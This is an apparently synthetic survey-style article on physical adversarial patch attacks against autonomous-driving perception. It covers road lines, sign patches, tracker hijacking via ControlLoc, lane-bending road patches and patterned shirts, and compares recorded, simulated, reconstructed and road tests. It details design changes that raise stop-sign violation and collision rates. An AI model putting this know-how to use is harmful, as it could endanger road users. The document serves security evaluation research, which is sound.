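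In *Attacking Vision-Based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, an early study in CARLA, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2020) painted plain black lines on the road, which only a handful of values, such as position and angle, can describe. They chose these values with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the score from the trials so far and next tries values where the score could be high or is still very uncertain. The lines caused driving errors, particularly at right turns, and some made the car follow a path that the researchers had chosen. The attack needed no fine detail, so in principle anyone with black paint could copy it. However, Wong and colleagues point out that it was tested on a driving model written for an older version of CARLA, without the controllers and positioning rules of later programs.

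Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) also searched for a pattern without using gradients in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the CARLA Simulator*. They covered vehicles in enlarged, repeating mosaics, which left far fewer colours to choose than a detailed texture would.

Some of Boloor's group later switched to gradients. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) placed coloured rectangles into recorded video with a formula that accounted for perspective and colour. In CARLA, using gradients found more effective attacks than Bayesian optimisation did. A formula therefore seems the best choice for a flat pattern on a road or a sign, and the more elaborate substitutes are worth using mainly on curved surfaces. Whichever the attacker uses, an attack may fail in the final drive because the driving program resists it or because the substitute reproduced the pattern's appearance inaccurately.

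### The experiment by Wong and colleagues

Wong and colleagues tested three driving programs, called agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a short list of positions the car should pass through, and a controller turns these into steering and throttle. Rails predicts the controls directly. All three use camera images and no lidar. The researchers left the agents' weights, code and settings as submitted and assumed that the attacker knew only the weights of the image model. Without a patch, all three agents completed the two test routes with no infractions.

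For an agent that predicts controls, the loss for a stopping attack was 1 − b, where b is the braking command from 0 to 1. For an agent that predicts waypoints, it was

A = Σᵢ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

with the car at (0, 0). Waypoints 2, 4 and 6 metres ahead give a loss of 56, and waypoints 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres ahead give 0.14. Reducing the loss therefore pulls the planned path back towards the car until there is nowhere left to go. For steering attacks, the loss measured how far the predicted speed and direction were from values the attacker had chosen. The researchers added the penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns described earlier, and another for saliency, meaning how much a pattern stands out.

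The researchers collected frames by driving each agent along a straight road five times and through a right turn eight times, because the agents' behaviour varied more at the turn. After optimising the patches, they streamed them into the scene as textures. The paper gives the simulator as CARLA 0.9.10, but CARLA's changelog lists the functions for changing textures as new in 0.9.13. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, which anyone repeating the work would have to resolve first.

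The patches were large. The paper gives their sizes as "4m²" for stopping and "6m²" for steering, with patterns of "12px²" to "18px²". A square pattern can't contain exactly 12 pixels, so these figures presumably give the length of a side. On that reading, a stopping patch was 4 metres square, more than 30 times the area of a stop sign, and each cell of its pattern was 25 to 33 centimetres wide. A camera can still resolve cells that large from far away. Steering took two patches, each 6 metres square. A person watching the road would not mistake patterns of this size for dirt, but Wong and colleagues had assumed that nobody was watching.

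### Stopping worked and steering did not

On the straight road, the researchers tested TCP under four conditions: no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch optimised without their corrections for light and colour, and one optimised with them. Only the last stopped the car, and it did so in all three trials. A tester who had tried only the uncorrected patch might have concluded that TCP was robust. Corrected patches also stopped NEAT and Rails. The results are clear for this stretch of road, but three trials in one place cannot show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

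The steering attacks targeted TCP and NEAT, and at first every patch failed. On the straight road, the patches made TCP's network aim left, towards the opposite lane, but the car did not steer left. At the right turn, the patches were meant to make the car go straight. TCP's network predicted a weaker turn, but the car still turned normally.

The cause was a rule in each agent's code. The agent gets its position from GPS and has a list of points along its route. If the waypoints lead too far from the next route point, the agent discards them and steers towards that point instead. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the patches did push the car out of its lane. They calculate that the GPS rules alone make a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2.

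NEAT kept turning right even with its rules switched off. The researchers think this is probably because of its PID controller, which sets the steering from the present error, the error accumulated over recent frames and how fast the error is changing. To check, they replaced the network's prediction with a constant aim angle. The car stayed in its lane with the rules on and left it with the rules off. The controller can therefore pass on a strong and steady error, so the patch's effect on NEAT was probably too weak or too brief to get through the controller.

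The same rules gave no protection against attacks that stop the car. The rules replace only the steering angle, and a car that has stopped on its route does not trigger them. A rule to detect unexplained stops would be harder to write, because a car often has good reason to stop between two route points. The protection against steering attacks also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the GPS signal, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

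### What the "Unlit" material changes

CARLA's simulated daylight bleached the patches' colours. Wong and colleagues considered modelling this effect in the optimisation, but instead switched off lighting on the patch by setting its material to the "Unlit" shading model. An Unlit surface shows only its emissive colour, which they set to the patch's pattern, so sunlight, lamps and shadows do not affect it.

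This made the patch's appearance in the camera image much easier to predict. Small random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation during optimisation covered the remaining differences. The researchers could also test whether a pattern misled an agent without relying on a formula to predict the effect of sunlight. When a steering patch failed, they could look for the cause in the agent's code without wondering whether the sun had washed the pattern out.

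An Unlit patch behaves like a glowing screen rather than paint. It would keep its full contrast in shade, where a printed patch would lose some, and it would glow at night. Pasting a patch into the finished image has the same fault, but with an Unlit patch the simulator still models perspective, passing traffic and the car's reaction. Wong and colleagues mention different lighting conditions in their evaluation, but moving the sun changes only the surroundings of an Unlit patch. The patch that stopped TCP was corrected for the small colour errors that remained after the lighting was switched off, so its success is not evidence that a painted pattern would work in daylight.

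The shortcut weakens the main result on stopping more than the one on steering. The stopping attacks may have succeeded partly because the patches kept colours that a print would lose. The steering attacks failed even with those colours, and duller ones would hardly have helped, so the finding that GPS rules can overrule a patch is more secure. Returning the finished patches to an ordinary lit material and repeating the drives with the sun in several positions would test the stopping result directly.

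## What tests on recordings, in simulators and on roads can show

A patch that stops a simulated car may have no effect on a real one. Road tests avoid this problem, but they are slow, expensive and harder to repeat, so most researchers use recorded images, a simulator or, more recently, a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded street. The conclusions a test can support depend on which conditions it holds fixed.

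| Test | What stays fixed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into recorded images | Road, traffic, light and the camera's path | How often a model fails across thousands of real scenes | Whether a print would look the same, and what the car would do next |
| Patch rendered in a simulator | Anything the tester chooses | Whether the pattern changes the output or the drive in that simulated world | Whether the software reacts to real images in the same way |
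| Patch inserted into a reconstruction | One real place, in the light of the recording | From which positions the patch works there | Other light, and views far from the recorded path |
| Printed patch on a track or road | The print, the car and the site | That the attack works on that system in those conditions | How often it would work elsewhere |

### The case for pasting

The best argument for pasting patches into recordings is that it allows tests in many more scenes. *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on driving systems built around multimodal language models, includes a test of printed patches in 10 real scenes. If an attack works in half of all scenes, a sample of 10 could easily give between two and eight successes. A sample of 14,000 would give an estimate within about 1 percentage point of the true rate.

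Recorded images contain the trees, dirt and clutter that simulated towns lack. Any laboratory can rerun a test on the same images, with and without the patch, and no one has to go onto a road.

The usual objection is that pasted patches look wrong, with the wrong slant and too much contrast. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark to fix this. They took 14,651 signs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from around the world, and worked out a separate transformation for each one. Four reference points on the sign's outline give the perspective. For the light, they replace each colour value P in the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

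P′ = α × P + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.4 on a shaded sign, black areas of the patch become 0.1 and white areas become 0.4. An attacker can compute gradients through both steps.

To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. Using full perspective, rather than just moving and resizing the patch, reduced the error in its corner positions by about a third.

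They then attacked three detectors whose weights they knew, using one pattern for each type of sign. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches each | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

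The smallest patch, about 25 centimetres square, added only 11 to 18 percentage points. This supports Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, but two large patches added 46 to 54 points. For a simpler version of the benchmark, which sorts signs into 11 shapes and sizes, the paper's text reports that the smallest patch added 8 to 12 points, but the figures in its results table give 23 to 32.

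The more useful finding is that the pasting method changes the measured success rate. The researchers also ran a cruder test, common in earlier work, that pasted a drawing of a patched sign onto random backgrounds. The smallest patch succeeded against YOLOF 89% of the time in this test and 39% of the time on the real signs. Across all the detectors and patch sizes, the crude test overstated success by 13 to 61 percentage points. It also ranked the types of sign differently, so a tester could not have used it to find out which signs were most at risk. Leaving out the lighting step alone raised the success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

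This is good evidence that crude pasting exaggerates the danger. It is weaker evidence that careful pasting estimates the danger accurately, because the check against photographs compared corners and colours, not the detectors' outputs. A pasted patch can look nearly right but lose the detail that causes a detector to make errors.

### A thousand photographs of printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) compared printed patches with the same patches pasted into ordinary photographs. They made 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report a particular object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the prints in public places, at various distances and angles.

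The table shows how often the detector reported the chosen object when the attacker knew its weights. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the image.

| Detector | All pasted | All printed | Small pasted | Small printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Most of the apparent loss from printing in the first two columns seems to come from patch size. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Small patches rarely produced the chosen object, whether pasted or printed. Among them the gap almost disappears, and for Faster R-CNN it reverses.

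Braunegg and colleagues also counted cases in which the detector reported any object at all on the patch. By this looser measure, the rate for small patches for Faster R-CNN fell from 80% when they were pasted to 41% when they were printed. Patch size may again explain some of the drop, since even the smallest pasted patches were larger than a typical printed one. The measure also favours the attacker. Detectors often reported square patches as kites, and because every photograph in the set contains an adversarial patch, the set can't show how often they would do the same with an ordinary colourful card.

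Later researchers have mainly used the photographs to study defences. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches for that purpose. Testers cannot move the camera in either benchmark, so they cannot trace what happens to one patch as a car approaches.

### From a recording to a billboard to a poster

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested one kind of attack on recorded images, in the CARLA simulator and on a street. They attacked segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, pavement and so on. They measured performance by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree by the total area that either covers, and the mean is taken over all classes. If the true road and the predicted road each cover 100 pixels and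 share 80, the score for road is 80/120, or 0.67.

The recorded images came from Cityscapes, a collection of frames from urban drives. The researchers optimised one set of patches for a fixed position in the image and another for an average over many positions and sizes. In CARLA, they put new patches made in the same two ways on three roadside billboards. The table shows how much each patch lowered the score compared with a random pattern. The CARLA figures are ranges across the three billboards.

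| Model | Fixed position, pasted | Fixed position, CARLA | Averaged, pasted | Averaged, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.04 |
| BiSeNet | 0.24 | 0–0.02 | 0.18 | 0.01–0.08 |
| DDRNet | 0.18 | 0–0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.10 |

The fixed-position patches had the strongest effect on recordings but almost none in the simulator. The averaged patches lost much of their effect in the simulator on two models but kept it on DDRNet. Ranking the two methods by how well they worked when pasted into recordings would therefore have favored the wrong one.

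A third kind of patch used the exact positions of the billboard and the camera in every training image. It usually did at least as well as the averaged patches, and its largest effect was 0.13.

For the street test, they optimised a patch on 1,000 views recorded in their own city and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. Unlike a random poster, it changed ICNet's labels over a sizeable area around it, but it left the labels in distant parts of the image unchanged. The effect weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues also found in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* that the damage often stayed close to the patch.

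Nesti and colleagues question whether such attacks matter in practice because their effect declined from recordings to the street. The decline is real, but the move to the street may not be the cause, because other conditions also changed. The simulated billboards measured 3.75 × 7.5 metres, 14 times the area of the poster, and the researchers retrained the models for CARLA and made new patches at each stage. Even damage limited to the area near the patch could matter if the patch is on the back of the truck ahead.

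The researchers say the street test stayed small because they needed a corner where the model worked well and few vehicles passed, a large, rigid, high-resolution print, and weather that stayed the same throughout.

In *CARLA-GEAR*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues automate the simulated part with a tool that generates test images for segmentation, depth estimation and two kinds of object detection. It puts patches on nine billboard sites or the back of a truck, then places the car's camera at random positions nearby. The test sets for each site share a random seed, so the images are identical except for the pattern, which may be adversarial, random or absent. A road test cannot control conditions this closely. Other groups can also reuse the scenes, as *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) did with one of the billboards.

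The car does not drive in these tests, and the images are not quite like real ones. Nesti and colleagues had to adjust several of the networks to CARLA's images before the tests, and they list the difference between simulated and real images as an open problem. Changing the weather made little difference to the attacks, but the tests left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained for them.

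Patches described as tested in CARLA may have been pasted into the simulator's images afterwards rather than rendered by it. This was the case in an evaluation run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). To render the patches properly, the researchers had to rebuild all 20 scenes because the released data lacked the necessary information.

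Some patches developed in simulation still work when printed. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a patch trained on simulated images made a model label a real cylinder as a cube. However, the real test consisted of 100 photographs of simple shapes, which differ greatly from street scenes.

### Driving a recorded street again

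Researchers can now use recorded frames to model the real street where an attack would take place, rather than testing in a simulated town. They can do this in two ways. A neural radiance field is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Gaussian splatting stores the scene as a cloud of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity.

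Both methods compute a pixel by adding up what lies along the line of sight, from front to back:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob and αᵢ is its opacity. If a blob of brightness 200 and opacity 0.6 lies in front of a solid one of brightness 100, the pixel is 200 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 = 160. A program adjusts all the blobs until the computed images match the recorded ones. The sum is simple enough to provide gradients, which Unreal Engine does not provide.

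After that, the tester can change the blobs on a sign and put the camera somewhere new. The program drives the street again in a closed loop by moving the camera between frames according to the driving software's steering and braking.

Yuan and Zhang used Gaussian splatting to study patches in 2026, but they moved the camera themselves and did not connect any driving software. The blobs that already form a sign's surface are too coarse for the patch's detailed pattern, and new blobs fitted to one picture may float in front of the sign. So they kept the old blobs in place, added small new ones for the pattern, and held the new ones close to a plane fitted to the surface.

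Yuan and Zhang checked the reconstruction directly against photographs of seven real objects with printed patches. The attack succeeded on 45.3% of the photographs and 46.0% of the matching reconstructed views. At close range and steep angles, where pasting had badly overstated the danger, the reconstruction correctly gave a success rate of zero. Beyond 3 metres, it overstated the success rate, giving 42% against 25% in the photographs for head-on views, and 35% against 20% for moderate angles. They think this is because the object covers few pixels at that distance, so small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more.

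The reported overall consistency of 99.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is 100% minus the difference between the two average success rates. A patch that fooled the model in one half of the printed views and in the opposite half of the reconstructed ones would still score 100%. Pasted patches score 93.5% on the same measure despite the error at steep angles.

They then rendered 2,457 views of each of 28 street scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. They optimised the patches to hide traffic signs from one viewpoint. Moving the camera one way often weakened the patches more than moving it the other way, since a car passes a sign on one side only. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, also failed from different positions. The printed test used a classifier and covered only a few metres around each object, so it does not confirm the results for detectors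 on streets.

Reconstructions have two weaknesses that matter for patches. The first is that they keep the lighting of the original recording. A brightness of 60 could come from a white surface in deep shade or a dark grey one in full sun, and the program stores only the 60. A tester who adds a patch therefore has to guess how bright it should be, and can't easily replay the drive at dusk. REAP's percentile method would give a reasonable guess for the patch's brightness, but it would not move the shadows to match a different time of day.

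The other weakness is that the program has little information about places the camera never went. Suppose a sign stands 4 metres to the right of the recorded path. From 10 metres away, the camera sees it about 22 degrees off to the side. If the patch makes the car swerve 3 metres to the left, the angle grows to 35 degrees, and blobs that looked right from the lane may separate into streaks and gaps. The driving software may then react to those flaws instead of the patch. The images therefore become least reliable in the drives where a steering attack works best. Recording the street from several lanes would help, but it requires more driving.

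A reconstruction can contain things that no printer could make. Its blobs may change colour with the viewing direction, so a sign can look normal from one side and altered from another. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this effect by tampering with the scene file itself, including files for scenes with a stop sign. A laboratory that downloads its scenes has to check them for tampering, and one that inserts its own patches has to ensure that every view shows the same print.

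### How far the results carry over

The measured gaps range from less than 1 percentage point to about 60, and their direction varies. Crude pasting exaggerated success on road signs, but Yuan and Zhang's pasted patches did worse than printed ones beyond 3 metres. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction to a success rate from recorded images. None of these figures isolates the gap between a driving simulator and a road. Nesti and colleagues came closest, but they changed the patch, its size and the model along with the setting.

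To measure that gap, researchers would need to use the same patches and software throughout. They could print about ten patterns of different strengths, plus a random one, and film them on a closed track from a car with a known camera. They would also build the track in a simulator, reconstruct it from a clean recording, and paste the patterns into that recording. They should publish the predictions from all three methods before the first drive, so that nobody could tune the simulator to match the track results.

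Researchers should compare the results view by view, because averages can hide large errors. In a second round, the software would control the brakes, and a soft target would replace anything the car could damage. The researchers would then compare where the real and simulated cars stopped.

Anyone checking a simulator against road drives would also have to repeat the drives to measure how much the results vary. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds and found that the pixel values still varied. If a patch stops the real car in 12 of 20 drives on Monday and 8 of 20 on Tuesday, a simulator that predicts 10 is as accurate as can be expected.

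If a patch works about half the time, measuring the difference between its success rates on the road and in the simulator to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 independent drives in each. Fewer drives would be enough to learn whether the simulator ranks the ten patterns correctly. A simulator that passed only this ranking test could still help engineers choose between two designs, but they could not use it to estimate how often a patched sign would cause a crash.

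## Whether a wrong detection becomes a wrong manoeuvre

A car that misses a stop sign in one frame will usually still stop for it, because the detector gets many more frames, the tracker keeps earlier detections, and the car doesn't have to brake until it is within stopping distance. An attack on the detector changes how the car drives only if the errors persist long enough, and at the right distances, to overcome these safeguards. Researchers have tested this for stop signs, lane centring, object tracking and false stop signs on clothing, with very different results.

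### Stopping distance and the tracker's memory

A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v² / (2a). With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and 20 metres at 35 mph. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 26 metres to stop from 30 mph. To cause a wrong manoeuvre, a patch has to fool the detector around the point where the car must start braking, because the detector has time to recover from an error made much farther away, and an error that begins closer comes too late.

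Trackers guard against brief errors with two thresholds, which Wang and colleagues call H and R. A tracker starts to follow an object only after the detector finds it in H consecutive frames, and drops it after R consecutive misses. One pair of values the researchers tested is H = 4 and R = 40.

If the tracker already follows the sign, the attacker has to hide it for 40 frames in a row. At 20 frames a second, this takes two seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in that time. If a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of 40 misses in a row is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. If the patch works in 98% of frames, the chance is 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even an attack that fools the detector in 98% of frames may not affect the tracking results.

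Keeping the tracker from starting is easier, because the attacker only has to prevent a run of four detections before the car reaches its stopping distance. An appearing attack needs even less, because four consecutive false detections, lasting a fifth of a second, can make this tracker follow an object that does not exist.

### Five stop-sign attacks and no violations

Wang and colleagues tested the strongest published attacks on four detectors: Eykholt's stickers, two patterns from Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack called FTE, which they ran against two versions of YOLO. They filmed full-size prints from the driving lane and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of the nine distance bands mentioned earlier.

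The researchers simulated the patches' effect in the SVL simulator without including the patches in the scene. At every frame, their software read the sign's true position from the simulator, treated it as a detection, and kept or discarded it at random. If a detector had missed the real sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the software discarded 60% of the detections at that distance.

| Attack | Detector | Success over the whole approach | Violations in 30 drives |
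|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's stickers | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0 |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0 |
| Zhao's pattern | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0 |
| Zhao's pattern | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0 |

The drives were split equally between 25, 30 and 35 mph. Zhao's pattern on YOLOv3 shows why the tracker always picked up the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the car had to brake about 15 metres from the line. Between 20 and 25 metres away, YOLOv3 found the altered sign in 38.2% of frames, compared with 80.1% for an ordinary sign. But between 15 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph, the car crosses those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames a second. At that detection rate, the chance of at least four detections in a row among seven frames is about 86%.

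The finding that five attacks caused no violations is weaker than it sounds. The attack on Faster R-CNN hid the sign only beyond 40 metres, so it hardly tested the stages after detection. Wang and colleagues used a differently trained copy of the detector, which may explain the attack's limited effect. Also, 30 drives without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

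Discarding detections independently may also understate the danger, because real misses tend to cluster when neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a detector misses a sign in 10 of 20 frames, the misses might all be consecutive, and a tracker with R = 10 would then drop the sign. If the software instead discards each detection with a probability of 50%, only 0.6% of 20-frame sequences contain a run of at least ten misses.

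The outcome also depended on the brakes and the tracker. Wang and colleagues ran the FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. The car never ran the stop sign when it could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4, which lengthens the stopping distance from 20 metres to 36, it ran the sign in 20% of drives with one tracker setting and in 50% with another that dropped objects after five missed detections. The average over all six combinations was 18%. The same patterns had caused no violations before, so a car that brakes gently for passenger comfort has less protection than the main result implies.

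### Hiding the sign at the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the distances that earlier attackers had optimised for. Those attackers varied the sign's size at random during optimisation, with every size in pixels equally likely. But by the pinhole rule, the sign's size s in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so when a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has that size is proportional to 1/s².

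With the 0.75-metre sign and 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, the sign grows from 15 to 30 pixels as the car approaches from 50 metres to 25, and from 60 to 75 pixels as it approaches from 12.5 metres to 10. Sampling pixel sizes uniformly gives these two ranges equal weight, although a car at constant speed spends ten times as long in the first.

The researchers first changed the optimisation to sample each sign size s in proportion to 1/s². They also restricted it to the distances that can affect the outcome, from where the detector begins to find an ordinary sign down to the stopping distance. Optimising over a wide range of sizes wastes effort on the last few metres. In a test on YOLOv2 done entirely in simulation, a pattern optimised over a wide range hid the sign in 99% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but only 1% at 15 to 20 metres. A pattern optimised only for small sizes hid it in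 7% and 81% of frames at those distances, respectively.

The table lists violation rates for the redesigned patterns over ten drives per case. The original patterns caused no violations in any of these cases.

| Attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average is 72%, so the "around 70%" increase that Wang and colleagues report means about 70 percentage points, starting from zero. The new size distribution alone averaged only 20%, and the restricted range alone only 28%.

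The attacks on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 worked better at higher speeds because a faster car must start braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 25 mph, the attacker must keep the sign hidden until the car is about 10 metres from it. The redesigned pattern for YOLOv5 succeeded in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the car stopped every time. The 10% in the table came from another version with a smoothness penalty.

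The empty cells are cases that Wang and colleagues left out. They say they included only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, which implies that it sometimes failed to stop in the others. But in their first set of results they report no violations with ordinary signs at any of the three speeds, and they don't explain the difference. Either way, YOLOv2's limited range makes it a poor test of an attack at 35 mph.

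The finding that unmodified attacks fail did not extend to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also tested an older attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer. With the original pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of drives, and with a redesigned one, in 82%. They measured the detection rates by adding the pattern to recorded video instead of printing it, which may exaggerate those rates. The comparison also has no pedestrian in a plain shirt, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

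### A road patch that bends the lane

Sato and colleagues' attack on lane centring affected the steering more directly. OpenPilot's network represents the lane lines as curves, and a controller steers the car towards the middle of them. If the attack bends the curves to one side, the controller steers that way, so the attacker doesn't need to hide an object or delete a track.

The attackers could not compute gradients through the controller, so they optimised the patch to bend the detected lane as far as possible to one side and relied on the controller to follow it. They used only shades of grey darker than the lane markings so that the patch would look like dirt.

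"Dirty Road Can Attack" (Sato et al., 2021) tested an adversarial road patch against an automated lane-centering system in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. The car left its lane in at least 97.5% of them, after 0.9 seconds or less on average, well under a driver's typical reaction time. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

The researchers also tested a real car. Instead of putting a patch on the road, they fed a recorded trace of the attack into the car's system, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. This is good evidence that wrong steering of this kind ends in a collision and that emergency braking can't be relied on to prevent it. The evidence that a printed patch would cause the wrong steering comes only from the simulator and the altered recordings.

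The attack also assumes a road with no vehicle close ahead. The result applies to driver-assistance systems that follow the lane markings. A car that also checks its path against a planned route might have corrected the error, just as other programs overrode the effect of Wong and colleagues' steering patches.

### Taking over the tracker

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the tracker's memory, which had protected the car from the stop-sign attacks.

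A tracker links a new box to an existing track if the two overlap enough, usually measured by intersection over union, as in the segmentation tests. If two boxes of the same size are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted 50 pixels sideways, their intersection over union is 50/150, or a third. A tracker that accepts any value above 0.3 would treat the shifted box as the same vehicle, now moving quickly to the side.

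The attack first erases the real box around a vehicle and creates a false one, shifted as far as the tracker's matching limit allows. It then hides the vehicle from the detector for a few frames. The tracker projects the apparent sideways motion forward and keeps the false track for up to R frames. When the detector finds the vehicle again, its real position is too far from the false track to match, so the tracker waits H frames before starting a new one. The memory that lets a car keep track of a stop sign also preserves these errors, so a successful attack on a few frames can cause dozens of wrong ones.

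Ma and colleagues used this in two attacks. In a "move-out" attack, the vehicle ahead seems to drift out of the lane, and the attacked car drives into it. In a "move-in" attack, a vehicle at the roadside seems to drift into the lane, and the attacked car brakes unnecessarily.

In digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, the attack broke the link between vehicle and track 98.1% of the time and needed 2.8 frames on average. The physical test used a 32-inch monitor mounted on the back of a vehicle, because a printed patch can't switch from shifting the detection box to hiding it. The monitor played an ordinary advertisement with four adversarial frames inserted. The test covered four lateral positions, six backgrounds and three kinds of light, with five clips of each combination. The attack succeeded in 79% of the clips overall, and in 87% of those filmed under cloud, 77% in sun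 and 73% at night. An earlier tracker attack, reproduced for comparison, never worked outdoors.

They then measured how the false track moved in these clips and injected that movement into Baidu Apollo, running in the simulator Wang and colleagues had used. At speeds from 10 to 70 kilometres per hour, the move-out attack caused collisions in 72.1% of runs, and the move-in attack caused unnecessary emergency stops in 82.9%. Neither outcome occurred without the attack. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 72.5% and 96.3%, and does not explain the 13-point gap for the stops.

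Move-out attacks worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car may not reach the vehicle ahead before the tracker recovers, but move-in attacks worked worse, because a fast car may pass the parked vehicle before its false track enters the lane.

These results show that a brief detector error can defeat a tracker, but Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker with more freedom than someone who puts up a sticker. Their attacker knows the detector's weights and the tracker's matching threshold, and has a screen that can change within a fraction of a second. As in the stop-sign study, the software controlling the simulated car never processed an image of the patch. Apollo can also combine cameras with lidar, and it often corrected the error when lidar was the main sensor.

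### Two pedestrians with half a flower each

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues rendered their patch in the scene and let the driving program react to it. They found that their camellia pattern was too small on one T-shirt, so they split it between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. In some runs the pedestrians stood still. In others they walked along the pavement at the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer.

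The driving program was SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret the scene. It was the only one of 27 available programs that reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on when there was none. The researchers removed the real sign from one junction in CARLA and ran each condition ten times. They counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely and the program reported a stop sign while stopping.

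| On the shirts | Pair walking | Pair standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ordinary picture of the flower | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Adversarial flower | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A single pedestrian never stopped the car, whether standing or walking. With the adversarial flower, the difference between walking and standing pairs, 5 against 0, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The difference between the adversarial flower and the ordinary picture would arise by chance about 65% of the time, and the difference between the adversarial flower and plain shirts about 14%. So there is reasonable evidence that movement mattered, but almost none that optimising the pattern did. When the pair walked, the ordinary picture produced slightly more stop-sign reports than the adversarial one, an average of 23.0 per run against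 22.3.

The number of wrong detections was also a poor guide to what the car did. With the adversarial flower, the standing pair produced 25.8 stop-sign reports per run, more than the walking pair, yet the car never stopped. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think the walking pair made a complete stop more likely because it kept slowing the car before the junction.

The study covers one program at one junction, and it set the pedestrians' speed directly from the simulated car's velocity. Real accomplices would have to judge the car's speed by eye and could keep up only with a slow car.

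### How rarely researchers measured the drive

Most of the literature offers no evidence on whether a wrong detection leads to a wrong manoeuvre. Shen and colleagues surveyed 53 papers covering 63 attacks and defences, and found that researchers had measured the effect on the whole vehicle for only 16 of the 63 (25.4%). For attacks and defences involving camera object detection, the most heavily studied part of the chain, the share was 7.4%. In comparable surveys, the equivalent share was 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech recognition.

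Cost is much of the reason researchers seldom test these attacks on a whole car. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, and a laboratory also needs a track and a way to crash safely. Simulators are much cheaper, but researchers have to modify them for each attack. Shen and colleagues built a shared simulation platform to reduce that work and used it to test stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car.

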